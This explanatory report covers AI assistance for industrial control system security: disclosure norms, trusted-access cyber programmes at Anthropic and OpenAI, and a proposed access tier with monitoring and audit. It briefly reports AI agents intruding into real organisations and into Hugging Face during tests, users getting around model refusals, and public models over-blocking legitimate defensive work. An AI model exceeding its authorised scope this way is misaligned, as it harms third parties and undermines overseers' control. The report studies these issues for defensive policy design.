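In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who report flaws. Anthropic allows security research on systems that the user owns or operates, with the owner's authorisation, or within the scope of a bug bounty or disclosure policy. A PLC vendor might use a bounty to invite anyone to examine its controller. But the vendor doesn't own the controllers it has sold, so its invitation doesn't cover one installed in a customer's pump house.

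Shared equipment also causes problems. The contractor with twenty customers may connect to all of them through one server. If the town asks a tester to check its remote connection, the test could reach that server, where a mistake would affect nineteen other towns that didn't agree to the test. The tester also needs the contractor's consent, and without it should stop at the town's end of the connection.

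A test done entirely on the owner's bench can still produce a method that works elsewhere, so the owner's permission to run the test doesn't make the result safe to publish. If the flaw is in the product, every other owner of that product has an interest in how the researcher handles it. This is why, under the sector's norms, researchers report the result to the vendor or a coordinator first.

### Legal protection for good-faith research

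In May 2022 the US Department of Justice directed federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The research has to avoid harming individuals or the public, and its results must be used mainly to make the type of device studied, or its users, more secure. Finding flaws to extort a device's owners isn't good-faith research, even if the finder calls it research (Legal News, 2022).

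This is a policy about whom to prosecute, so a later administration could change it, and it doesn't stop a vendor from suing. It also protects researchers least when their work is most physically dangerous. A researcher who examines a PLC on a bench can easily show that the work avoided harming the public, but one who probes a working water plant without permission would find that much harder, even if nothing went wrong.

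British researchers have argued for years that the Computer Misuse Act of 1990 leaves them legally exposed. In May 2026 the government committed to reforming the Act, a step that CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign welcomes King’s Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act* called a turning point. But Jen Ellis, an independent adviser to the government, told The Record that the proposal was "much narrower" than the legal defence that researchers had hoped for.

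A model can explain these rules to a researcher, but it shouldn't treat them as a test of whether to help, because legal work can still produce a tool that would endanger industrial plants.

### A student asks how Stuxnet was discovered

If a security researcher asks how Stuxnet was discovered, the model should simply answer. VirusBlokAda, a small antivirus company in Belarus, found it in June 2010 while investigating a customer's computers in Iran that kept restarting. Symantec's analysts and Ralph Langner then helped work out what it was meant to do to industrial controllers. The story is public, and it shows why ordinary computer faults are worth investigating.

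This case is hard only if a safeguard reacts to the word "Stuxnet". The student may well ask next why the operators saw normal readings, and the model can answer that in general terms too, because people who defend plants need to know that a screen can show false values. If the student then asks for software that would do the same to a controller now on sale, the request is no longer about history. The model can decline that part without treating the earlier questions as suspicious.

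### A researcher with a second-hand controller

Here the researcher truthfully says, "I own this PLC", and wants to know whether its password protection is any good. No one's water supply depends on the device. But an attacker can buy the same model and make the same claim just as truthfully, so proof of purchase would establish authority to test the device but not intent.

The model therefore has to decide mainly by what help it would be giving. It can explain how the protection should work and help set up a test bench with no outside connection. It can also help judge whether odd behavior is a flaw or a documented function, which saves the vendor a pointless report. If the researcher is only locked out, the manufacturer's reset procedure may be enough. The model should not write a reliable bypass, at least until it has better evidence about the person than a receipt.

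A used controller may still hold the program and passwords of the plant that sold it. NIST lists PLC backup files and shared passwords among the information owners may need to track. The researcher owns the hardware, but the plant never agreed to share its program or passwords. A model can suggest that the researcher tell the plant and erase the data, but it should decline to work out what the passwords might open.

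### A finder whose vendor is silent or gone

If the vendor doesn't answer, the finder can take the flaw to CISA, where the 45-day rule applies. The model can help record each attempt to reach the vendor, and can check whether the finder has been writing to an address the company abandoned.

If the vendor is defunct, there will never be a patch. The town's exposure to an ordinary flaw ends when it installs the patch, say on day 180, but if the PLC's maker has closed and the town plans to replace the controller in eight years, the exposure could last all eight years. NIST tells owners of unsupported equipment to look for other ways of supporting it and to consider further compensating measures, but they can only do that for flaws they know about.

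So the finder should still want a public advisory that describes the flaw briefly and focuses on protective measures. A model can help write the advisory and search public records for a company that bought the product line. It should decline to turn the finding into a public attack tool. The usual excuse for releasing such a tool is that it pressures the vendor, which doesn't apply here because there is no vendor.

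The finder may also want to warn the owners directly and ask the model to list plants that use the controller. That list would be just as useful to an attacker, so a coordinator is better placed to compile it. If the finder already knows of an affected plant, calling it is fine. NIST suggests that organisations publish and monitor an email address for such reports, which even a small town could do.

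### A contractor with a vague permission

A town's manager emails a contractor, "Please check our security." The contractor forwards the email to an AI agent and asks it to start testing. The email is genuine and the manager has the authority to send it, but the manager doesn't specify whether "our security" includes the PLC. The gas utility's consultants interrupted the gas supply even though their assignment was clearer than this one.

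The model should help turn the email into a proper authorisation before any testing starts on the network. The authorisation should name the systems the test includes, those it must leave alone, the dates, and the person who can stop the test. It should also say who will run the pumps by hand if the PLC stops, and whether the contractor may tell the vendor about any flaw in the product. Without that permission, a confidentiality clause could keep the product's other owners from hearing about the flaw. A model can draft all this in a few minutes, and an honest contractor waits perhaps a day for the signature.

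The contractor can use that day to go through the drawings and records. Once the town has signed, the agent should work on a test bed. Any test of the live PLC should wait for an outage with a person in charge.

A signed document can be forged, and a model reading it in a chat can't phone the town to verify it. Anthropic handles part of this problem outside the conversation. In-house teams that apply to Anthropic for access to offensive testing must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A firm that tests its customers' systems needs a separate approval from Anthropic.

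### Broad access and its risks

The best argument for giving researchers broad access to AI help is the record of what outsiders have found. Neil Smith and Eric Reuter, who found the train brake weakness, and the Project Basecamp team exposed problems that the industry had not addressed. Strict limits would seriously hinder people like these, since a lone researcher has less paperwork to show than a large company. OpenAI concedes that restrictions meant to prevent harm have made good-faith work harder.

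Those who favour restriction can point to how slowly plants patch. If 2,000 sites had a flawed controller and patched it no faster than the exposed devices in the 2017 study, a demonstration released two months after the advisory would still work at more than 1,400 of them. A researcher would need to be careless only once for the tool to get out, and the owners couldn't take it back. Developers also can't easily build a filter that stops only the dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* calls it a major challenge to make safeguards both strong and precise enough, because attackers and defenders use the same skills.

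These arguments mostly concern different kinds of work, so they conflict less than they seem to. Smith and Reuter's work was valuable because they found a flaw and reported it, whereas the danger to the 1,400 sites comes from a finished tool. A developer can help freely with understanding devices, reviewing code and checking suspected flaws, while being strict about demonstrations and live tests.

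That division has two weaknesses. First, withholding the last step will protect plants less as open models improve. The August attacks on Siemens controllers showed that people can use AI to turn published flaws into working scripts, so a good description of a flaw is closer to a tool than it used to be. Second, withholding that step hinders researchers now, because vendors and industries sometimes refuse to believe a flaw is real without a demonstration, as Smith says happened with the railroads. A researcher who works alone may then need the help that a developer is most reluctant to give a stranger, and Anthropic currently gives access for developing exploits only to organisations.

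## How existing trusted-access programmes treat critical infrastructure

A model can't tell from a chat message whether a researcher works for a real testing firm, but its developer can check before the conversation starts. Anthropic and OpenAI both run trusted-access tiers, which open stronger AI help to users who have proved who they are and accepted set conditions. Anthropic's scheme is the Cyber Verification Program. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and now runs it as part of a set of security products called Daybreak, with two tiers above the standard service, Blue and Red. Both companies revise their rules often. In early December 2026 the main differences were these:

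| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it verifies | Individuals for the lowest tier, organisations for all three | Individuals for Blue, organisations for Blue and Red |
| What it unlocks | Fewer blocks on its strongest models, in every tier | Fewer refusals, but on its strongest models only in Red |
| What it keeps | Users' data by default, with human review of flagged use | Users' data, unless the customer arranges otherwise |
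| Who decides | Anthropic, with the US government for the top tier | OpenAI |

Verification matters because public models now have strict limits on cyber work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's generally available models "block most cyber work" to limit what malicious users can do with them. Code review and other everyday tasks still need no special access. But if the town's contractor finds malware on the operator screen and asks a public model to analyse it, a safety filter may stop the work.

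### Anthropic's three tiers

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming suspected flaws | Authorised simulated attacks, developing exploits and attack tools | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
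| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

The caps limit the more dangerous access to small teams. On its developer platform, Anthropic counts every administrator as a user, and if a firm exceeds its cap, all its users lose access until their number is back within the cap. A firm with 70 testers and eight administrators who are not testers would have 78 users, three over the Red Team cap, so none of them could use the tier.

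No tier permits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (overloading a system until it stops working), physical-world damage, extortion, election interference, or anything the user says is malicious.

Two of those prohibitions are a problem for people who test plant equipment. Old controllers can freeze under ordinary traffic, so a laboratory has good reason to flood a spare PLC with messages to see whether it keeps working. A team testing whether a bad command can burn out a pump may have to destroy one. Anthropic's list makes no exception for test beds. The company may well allow such work, since it approves some teams to test power grids, but a tester would be wise to ask first.

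### Who gets to test a power grid

Specialized Access is for teams that do authorised, high-risk testing of systems such as power grids, aircraft software and the networks that banks use to transfer money. An applicant has to show that it is authorised to test such systems and list what it can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews every application in depth with the US government.

Running critical infrastructure doesn't by itself qualify an organisation, and Anthropic expects most operators to need only Defense Access, the lowest tier. This is sensible because that tier covers investigation, and a refinery's engineers spend far more time investigating odd shutdowns than attacking their own safety system. If the refinery also has a team that stages attacks, only that team needs a higher tier.

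It is less clear where a small plant's tester fits. Red Team Access covers authorised testing and accepts infrastructure operators with their own testing teams, but the tier that explicitly covers critical infrastructure is meant for "systemically important" systems. A town water works that supplies a few thousand people is unlikely to meet that standard, although it is critical to them. If Red Team safeguards blocked a test because it involved a PLC, the tester might not qualify for a higher tier.

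### OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI's programme began with automated identity checks, and in April 2026 the company added tiers for people willing to prove more about their work, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Daybreak Blue is for ordinary defensive work, such as responding to incidents and checking patches. Daybreak Red is only for organisations and covers advanced security assessments and controlled research into flaws.

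Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI has no separate tier for critical infrastructure. It applies the same condition to a power grid as to any other system: users must own it, operate it or have explicit permission to test it.

The two companies also differ in what their lowest tier offers. A utility with Defense Access can use Claude Mythos, Anthropic's strongest line of models for security work, with fewer blocks. A utility with Daybreak Blue gets fewer refusals on models such as GPT-6 Sol, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the organisation has Red. Red also gives access to specialised security models, although the latest of them, GPT-6 Cyber, requires another approval.

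OpenAI's arrangement limits what an impostor gains by passing the lighter checks for Blue. Anthropic's arrangement gives honest small operators a better model but relies more on its filters to separate defensive requests from offensive ones. OpenAI says in its troubleshooting guide that it is working to extend reduced refusals on its Astra models to Blue, which would make the two arrangements more similar.

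### Proving who you are

To apply for Defense Access, an individual shows Anthropic a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number as well. Both describe their security work.

Red Team Access requires more evidence. An in-house team must document its organisation's security programme, for example with a recognised certificate or a bug bounty that has run for at least a year. Infrastructure operators may instead cite a security obligation in their sector, presumably something like the NERC rules for the power grid, and must also supply their listing in a sector registry. The team must also confirm that its tests are authorised and provide certifications, published work or a redacted test report.

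The town has no such team and wouldn't pass. Anthropic tells organisations that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm apply. A small firm without industry accreditation can still qualify if it has been registered for a year, publishes information about its testing services, employs at least two certified testers, and can show a recent report, contract or client reference.

OpenAI's checks on individuals rely heavily on account security. Before starting identity verification, applicants must be adults with a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that proves the owner is signing in. For companies, OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a business check through the verification firm Persona, followed by OpenAI's review of whether the organisation is suitable.

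A verified account is worth stealing, so both companies also require members to protect it. Anthropic's lowest tier requires two-step sign-in and new software keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, the sign-in must also resist phishing, and long-lived keys will no longer work. Red Team Access adds background checks, devices that the organisation controls and limits on outgoing network traffic. Specialized Access adds company-wide single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices. Anthropic can check some of this through account settings, but it relies mostly on the applicant's word for background checks. OpenAI requires single sign-on for Red and, by default, lets other software send requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved internet addresses.

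These controls can lock out legitimate users. An individual OpenAI user who loses every registered sign-in method has to use a saved recovery key and then wait 48 hours. An operator facing a chlorine alarm at two in the morning can't wait that long, or the two days Anthropic aims for in handling a new Defense application. Plants avoid lockouts on operator screens for this reason, though an operator locked out of an AI model loses only advice and can still stop the pump. The town should apply before an emergency and register a spare key.

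Verification problems can also originate with the company. OpenAI found a fault in its process, removed Blue access from the affected individual accounts and apologised. Users who received its notice had to apply again, with no guarantee of regaining access.

### What the companies keep

Anthropic requires members of its programme to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse. Automated systems flag suspicious activity, and people review the flags. Organisations that already have an exemption from data retention for Anthropic's Mythos or Fable models can use the programme internally without retention. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations hold the data in cloud storage they control.

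OpenAI's approval for Daybreak doesn't switch retention off. A customer that wants it off must arrange that for the specific account. If the customer also wants GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI generally requires a further arrangement called Private Safety Processing.

Retaining conversations lets a company notice a pattern that no single request reveals, such as questions from one account about controllers in fifty unrelated towns. But it also puts plant information on computers the utility doesn't control, so even a verified utility should leave its network drawings out of the conversation.

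The records also can't show the physical effects of a test, such as whether pumps stopped. They can show only what the tester asked for and what the model did. This limit matters more in a plant than in an office, and neither company's rules call for a report from the plant afterwards.

### Working through a contractor

The contractor who looks after the town's PLC has more paperwork than the town does. It works on twenty customers' systems, so it needs Anthropic's separate approval for each service it offers. The usual route is what Anthropic calls a managed service, in which the contractor's staff use the model and the towns receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed. OpenAI excludes security services for customers from ordinary Daybreak access and refers firms that offer them to a partner programme.

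The extra scrutiny is fair, because one careless contractor can affect twenty water supplies. It also fits Anthropic's aim of giving most defenders its strongest help without letting them steer the model directly. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), direct control by a user is the riskiest arrangement. Someone who receives only a patch or an alert has much less opportunity to misuse the model. A town without a control engineer loses little by not having direct access, because it needs a list of things to fix and someone to fix them.

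Anthropic extended the idea on 8 October with the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which it said would bring its models, on-site engineers and threat research to the defenders of operational technology (Anthropic, 2026). The programme works through 11 firms, which are to find and fix flaws in their customers' systems. Rockwell Automation and Hitachi make industrial equipment, while Dragos, Nozomi Networks and Insane Cyber specialise in securing plants. Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike are general security companies, and PwC, Deloitte, Accenture and Booz Allen Hamilton are consultancies.

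Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure*, reported that at launch Anthropic hadn't specified who would pay for the firms' use of its models, and that it was unclear how the firms would test and install fixes without disrupting utilities. The second question is harder because, even if a model writes a patch quickly, a plant may wait months for an outage before it can restart a controller. Rockwell's membership should help, since the company makes PLCs and can test a fix on its own products before any customer installs it.

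Anthropic makes modest claims for the programme. It conceded that infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*). It is starting with a small group of providers to learn what works.

### Who got in first

When Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026, it gave Mythos Preview to launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Suppliers of operational technology and their industry groups complained about being left out and pressed for access. Nextgov's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026) reports their argument that the first round favoured large technology and finance firms over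 a sector that hackers often target.

Anthropic partly addressed that complaint on 2 June, when it extended the project to about 150 more organisations, including some in power and water. Each had to meet its security requirements before getting access. Anthropic said that a successful attack on the code of any of them could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

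The town falls short of that figure by a factor of more than ten thousand. The company that makes its PLC might reach it, though, and the town probably gains more if the vendor finds a flaw before selling the PLC than if the town gets access to the model. The figure is a less useful test for weaknesses specific to one site, such as the modem in the pump house, which a vendor won't find by reviewing its own code.

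In October, Anthropic moved existing Glasswing members into Specialized Access without requiring them to seek approval again for current models. A utility that applies now, however, goes through the joint review with the government.

State governments had a separate route. GovTech's *Anthropic Offers States $100K in Credits to Test Mythos* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic invited states and other government agencies to join a group limited to 100 members. Johnson reports that by October the company said it had offered models and technical support to more than half the states.

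### Subsidies for small utilities

OpenAI made the largest offer to small operators on 3 September. Its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion in subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships, which the company wants defenders to use within six months. The groups with priority include water systems, grid operators, local governments, community banks, nonprofits and maintainers of open-source software. About 2,000 organisations and workspaces already had Daybreak approval at the time.

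After the July attacks on water utilities, OpenAI had made a smaller offer of access, technical help and up to $1 million in free credits to affected states and utilities. It says teams used this support to review code and configurations and to confirm fixes while water service continued. That work is useful, but the most urgent task for a utility with an exposed controller was to find the modem, and a model can help with that only by reminding someone to go and look for it.

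Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) notes that infrastructure organisations have long lacked money, staff and time for security. Credits directly help only with money. A town whose only operator also reads the meters can't make much use of a model that produces forty findings a day. The more promising part of the initiative may therefore be a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which already supports thousands of public bodies. The pilot combines access with guided training and hands-on help for an initial group that includes water systems.

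It is hard to tell how far the money will reach. OpenAI said the utilities at a meeting it hosted that week together serve more than half the US population. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* points out that this figure "measures the utilities that came to a meeting". It doesn't show how many of them use the tools. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* also warns that submitting the form guarantees neither funding nor model access.

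OpenAI had its own reasons to make the offer. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reported it in the context of the criticism OpenAI had faced since its own AI agent broke into Hugging Face during a July test. Subsidised access may also turn utilities into paying customers. Neither motive makes the help less useful to a town that gets it, but a manager should ask what access will cost once the subsidy ends.

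The federal government has encouraged such offers. According to S&P Global, an executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a central channel for infrastructure operators to work with the government and AI companies to patch flaws before anyone exploits them. The order also called on federal agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools. The American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned electric utilities, has started a programme to help its members assess their security, including that of their operational technology. A utility that doesn't know which of its systems are connected to the internet may at first benefit more from such an assessment than from access to a model.

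### Refusals and appeals

Users complain mainly about being blocked during legitimate work. A security researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) described being blocked by Anthropic's model in the morning and approved for the verification programme that afternoon. The researcher thought the system had worked, because the block was based only on the request, while the approval could take identity into account. This is encouraging for people who can prove what they do, but it is one case from an earlier version of the programme.

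Anthropic warns members that even after approval they may be refused help with work their tier allows, and says it is trying to reduce these errors. OpenAI asks users to report clearly defensive requests that its system blocks. It also accepts that some impostors will get through. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* describes the identity checks as one measure that works alongside other safeguards.

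Rejected applicants have few options. Anthropic lets them reapply after seven days, preferably with better evidence. OpenAI's support staff can't overturn an individual's failed identity check or explain which part failed. Both companies can judge their own decisions because no regulator gives utilities a right to these models. That may be tolerable while the models are a convenience, but it would be harder to defend if a utility needed one to keep up with attackers.

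### Operators outside the United States

Foreign operators also face doubts that have little to do with how well they run their plants. In October Anthropic listed among its considerations an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the capability to other uses or compel access to it. Anthropic might therefore refuse a well-run water company because the company's government could demand the use of its account. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, whereas OpenAI counts law enforcement bodies among its approved users.

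Daybreak isn't available in every region, and OpenAI began its $1 billion initiative in the United States, with plans to extend it to partner countries. Later in September, OpenAI offered Daybreak to Ukraine's government for defending civilian infrastructure. Ukraine had a clear need for it, since its national response team had handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025. But the offer came through an agreement with a ministry, which a single foreign utility can't easily arrange by itself.

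The partners Anthropic added to Glasswing in June came from more than 15 countries, and the company says it is working with the US government to make more organisations eligible in the US and abroad. An operator outside the US may still be uneasy that the US government helps decide whether it can use the top tier, particularly if the application describes weaknesses in the operator's own grid.

The US government can also affect access outside that tier. In 2026 it issued an export-control directive suspending all access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Customers had no say in the suspension, though Anthropic now offers newer versions of both models. A foreign grid operator that plans to use one of these models during an emergency needs a procedure that works without it.

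## Designing and auditing an access tier for this sector

Anthropic and OpenAI sort verified users mainly by the kind of security work they do. Access to a tier for industrial control systems would also have to depend on which plant the help is for and whether the work involves equipment in operation. Neither company offers a tier that would suit both a refinery and a small water works, but most of the parts of such a tier already exist, either in the companies' own programmes or in regulators' audits of the power grid.

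| Part of the tier | Practice in December 2026 | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of role | Anthropic asks infrastructure operators' attack-testing teams for a sector registry listing | Any utility can use its registry listing, and the developer phones the number in it |
| Authority over a system | Testing teams confirm that someone with authority approves each test | A signed authorisation names the plant, the systems and the dates |
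| Limits | By type of work | By type of work, and by test bed or live plant |
| Contractors | Separate approval for work on customers' systems | A separate workspace for each customer, who receives the record of use |
| Expiry | Software keys expire | Approvals expire too |
| Withdrawal | At the company's discretion | Risky abilities stop at once, and safe advice continues |
| Review | Company staff read flagged use | An outside auditor also reads samples and runs tests |
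| Appeal | The applicant applies again | A different reviewer decides within a fixed time |

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) uses the term *differential access* for shaping who gets AI hacking capabilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. Developers would promote low-risk help widely, manage access to riskier help, and deny the most dangerous help to nearly everyone. The more capable the model, the more mature a defender would usually have to be to get it. This rule puts town water utilities at a disadvantage because they are among what the proposal calls "low-maturity critical actors", organisations that society depends on but that have few people able to use such tools.

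### Proof of role

A utility's most convenient proof is its entry in a public register, such as a state regulator's list of water systems. Anthropic already tells applicants that it prefers evidence it can check independently and that a screenshot or LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

The register shows that the utility exists, but not that the applicant works there. The developer can check this by phoning the utility on the number in the register, not the one on the application. At half an hour each, 20,000 applications would take 10,000 hours, or about a year's work for five people. A large AI company can afford that, but a queue would form if hundreds of utilities applied in the week after an attack.

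Sellers of advanced AI chips have a similar problem with their customers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends that exporters collect a customer's address, incorporation date, affiliations and financial statements, along with the intended use and a promise that it isn't military. It suggests automating some of these checks because they take a lot of work. The checks suit companies better than towns, because a town's water department may have no incorporation date or separate accounts. A statement of intended use also adds little, since an impostor can write one as easily as the town's manager can.

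### Authority over a named system

Someone who works for the town may still have no right to test its PLC. The tier could therefore require written authorisation signed by a named official, as a contractor should get before any security test. The developer would attach it to the account, so that the contractor's AI agent could work only on the town's spare PLC, and only in March.

OpenAI described something close to this in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). It expected to widen access as it became more confident about who was using its models, which systems they were targeting and whether the work was authorised. It listed "approved-use scoping" among the safeguards it was improving.

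But a list of a plant's systems is useful to an attacker, and the developer would hold thousands of these lists. The plant could instead keep the list on its own gateway, which would block the agent from any address not on it. The developer would know who had signed the authorisation without knowing the addresses. But the developer would then have to trust the plant to set up the gateway correctly, and a small plant might not. The developer could reasonably require an inspection of the gateway before allowing any work on live equipment, and skip it for a plant that only wants help with its logs.

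### Test beds and live plants

Every approved member could get help investigating faults and intrusions, and a person would carry out any advice. Demonstrations of a flaw would need a named project with an end date and would stay on a test bed. The tier would allow commands to live equipment only during a planned outage, with the owner's approval and someone at the equipment who could stop it.

OpenAI made a similar distinction between its access levels in May 2026. In its published example, the model for ordinary verified defenders wrote a demonstration of a known flaw in web software but wouldn't run it against a live address. The more permissive model, available only to selected partners, built a tool that would. For a plant, even the most permissive level should require more than a request in a chat, because a seemingly harmless test can freeze an old controller.

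The tier can't depend on the model correctly identifying whether it is on a test bed, as Anthropic's accidental intrusions into real organisations showed. The network has to confine the model to the test bed, and the auditor has to check that it does.

The limits can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* bars verified users from "destructive or unauthorized testing", which raises the same problem for laboratories as Anthropic's prohibitions. A sector tier should explicitly allow destructive tests on an isolated test bed that the tester owns.

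A developer could offer a narrow model that only does certain security tasks instead of limiting a general one. *Asymmetry by Design* suggests training a smaller model to copy the useful abilities of a larger one, since users can sometimes get around a model's refusals and filters. According to the paper, nobody has yet shown whether this removes enough danger while leaving a useful tool. An engineer investigating an unexplained shutdown may need a model that can help with some chemistry as well as network traffic.

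The basic level would probably meet most of the sector's needs. *Asymmetry by Design* reviews five well-known attacks or campaigns against infrastructure and attributes all or most of each to mistakes in how owners set up their systems. Triton, the malware at the Saudi refinery, did use a major software flaw, contrary to what the paper says, but the controllers' key switches were also in the wrong position. Models can help find such mistakes by keeping an inventory and identifying connections that shouldn't exist, and neither task requires an attack tool.

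### Access through a contractor

Many small plants would use the tier only through a contractor. Electric utilities have experience with this arrangement because they often hire firms to do work that the mandatory security rules require. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC, audits compliance with these rules, and its *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) reports that the utility remains solely responsible even for tasks it has delegated.

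One utility hired a firm to keep its firewall rules up to date and remove any the utility didn't need. The firm didn't do the work, so unnecessary connections stayed open, and the utility had no procedure for noticing. Another utility had a contractor scan for flaws, interpret the results and decide what to fix first, but took no part in those decisions. An AI model would make it easier to leave everything to the contractor, because the reports would look thorough.

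A contractor serving twenty towns could have a separate workspace for each, limited to the systems that town had authorised. Each town would get a monthly list of sessions, with the date, person and purpose. The town's manager may not understand the technical work, but can compare the list with the contractor's invoices and ask about a session at three in the morning. This would take the contractor some time, and it couldn't ask the model to compare problems across towns unless the towns agreed.

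### Expiry and withdrawal

Access approvals can outlast the need for them because people change jobs and contracts end. A testing team of 75 that loses 10% of its staff a year would have seven or eight stale accounts by the end of the year if nobody removed them. Checking every three months would keep that to about two at most. Anthropic sets a time limit on software keys, but its published rules set none on the approval itself. *Asymmetry by Design* suggests that approvals should be revalidated regularly or end when a particular job is done. A plant tier could use both, with a yearly renewal for help with investigation and a fixed end date for each test.

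Expiry can also leave a legitimate operator without help during an attack. If the town misses a renewal email, its approval could run out on a Saturday, the day before an attack begins. A month's grace period for ordinary advice would avoid this, and anyone could get most of that advice without approval anyway.

The same reasoning applies to withdrawing access. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. A developer that suspects misuse of a plant account should stop demonstrations and live tests within minutes, without waiting for a hearing. It has much less reason to stop explaining alarms to somebody whose plant may be under attack.

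Access can also end through no fault of the user. *Asymmetry by Design* expects independent researchers to be among the first to lose access to dual-use abilities if a model suddenly becomes much more capable, because there are many of them and they are hard to oversee. They should at least get time to finish reports they have begun with a vendor. Otherwise a flaw could stay unfixed because the only person working on it lost access to the tool.

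### Two impostors and 999 refusals

Suppose 20,000 people apply and 20 of them are malicious. The checks stop 90% of the malicious applicants but also reject 5% of the 19,980 honest ones. They let in two malicious applicants and refuse 999 honest ones.

The refused group is 98% honest, with 999 honest applicants and 18 malicious ones. A refusal is therefore very weak evidence of bad intent, and developers shouldn't share lists of refused applicants as lists of suspects.

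The developer could tighten the checks or add an appeal. The table uses invented error rates for both options. It assumes that everyone who is refused appeals, and that the appeal admits 90% of the honest applicants and 10% of the malicious ones.

| Admission process | Malicious applicants admitted | Honest applicants refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original checks | 2 | 999 |
| Stricter checks, which stop 95% but wrongly reject 10% | 1 | 1,998 |
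| Original checks with an appeal | About 4 | About 100 |

The stricter checks keep out one more impostor but also turn away 999 more honest applicants. They are worthwhile only if an impostor is likely to do at least 999 times as much harm as one wrongful refusal. If a refusal costs a utility $500 in delay and extra work, the threshold is about $500,000. An impostor with tools for attacking live plants could easily do that much damage, but one who gets better help reading logs probably couldn't. The tier should therefore require stricter checks for attack tools than for help with logs.

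The appeal admits about 900 honest applicants who were first rejected, but it nearly doubles the number of impostors admitted. It would work better if it required new evidence that a real utility can easily provide, such as a call back from the number in the register. A different reviewer should decide the appeal within perhaps five working days and say which document was missing, but needn't reveal what made an application look forged. In the meantime, applicants could use a lower access level if they qualify for one, as Anthropic already allows.

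These figures may overstate how well the checks work. Nobody knows how many applicants are malicious, and the most dangerous ones are also the best at forging documents. Checks that stop 90% of impostors overall might stop hardly any who work for a foreign intelligence service.

A developer can also avoid most of the problem by admitting very few people. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's April plan to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams with Anthropic's much shorter list for Mythos Preview. A short list admits fewer impostors, but it leaves out thousands of plants that are never counted as refusals.

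### What to record and who may read it

*Asymmetry by Design* recommends monitoring how much people use a model and when, how they sign in, and what they ask it to do. Records of timing and sign-ins can reveal a stolen account without disclosing anything about a plant. The conversations are more useful for finding misuse, but may contain network drawings, customers' names and details of unfixed flaws.

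CISA and its partners warn in their guidance on AI in plants that collecting operational data in one place creates a risk, because an attacker could use the data to plan an attack with more precise physical effects. They also say that regulators may require an audit trail of decisions made with AI, so a plant can't count on avoiding this risk by keeping no records.

The grid's security rules already define protected information as information about a control system that someone could use to break in or threaten its security. According to FERC, the definition excludes single facts that pose no threat by themselves, such as a device's name or an address without context. That exception works badly for conversations with an AI model. An engineer may mention a device on Monday, its address on Wednesday and its missing patch on Friday. The full record would then meet the definition, even though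 no single message did.

A sector tier could treat the whole conversation as protected. Automated checks would scan every conversation, but the developer's staff would open one only if it had been flagged or for an audit, and would record the reason. The utility would see who had opened it. The developer might keep the conversations for 90 days and the records of sign-ins and timing for a year, since a patient intruder's pattern of activity may take months to emerge.

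The reviewers would have to know something about industrial plants. Otherwise, they might mistake a routine question about bypassing a shutdown for sabotage, even if the bypass would last only an hour, or see a request to hide an alarm as housekeeping. Few people have this knowledge, so employing them could be the most expensive part of the tier.

Technology can reduce the exposure. *Asymmetry by Design* mentions secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a processor where software can check data while keeping it hidden from the rest of the machine. It also mentions forms of encryption that allow some analysis without decrypting the data. Both techniques would be most useful for the automated checks, because a person judging whether a request was legitimate has to read it.

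The developer's records don't cover physical effects, so after any live test the owner could file a one-page report of who was present, whether anything stopped and whether a controller needed a restart. The auditor could compare the report with the model's record of the same hours.

### Why 300 clean sessions aren't enough

Suppose the tier's members hold a million sessions in a month. An auditor reads 300, chosen at random, and finds no misuse. If 1% of all sessions were misuse, the chance of finding none in 300 would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. So the auditor can say with 95% confidence that less than about 1% of the sessions were misuse.

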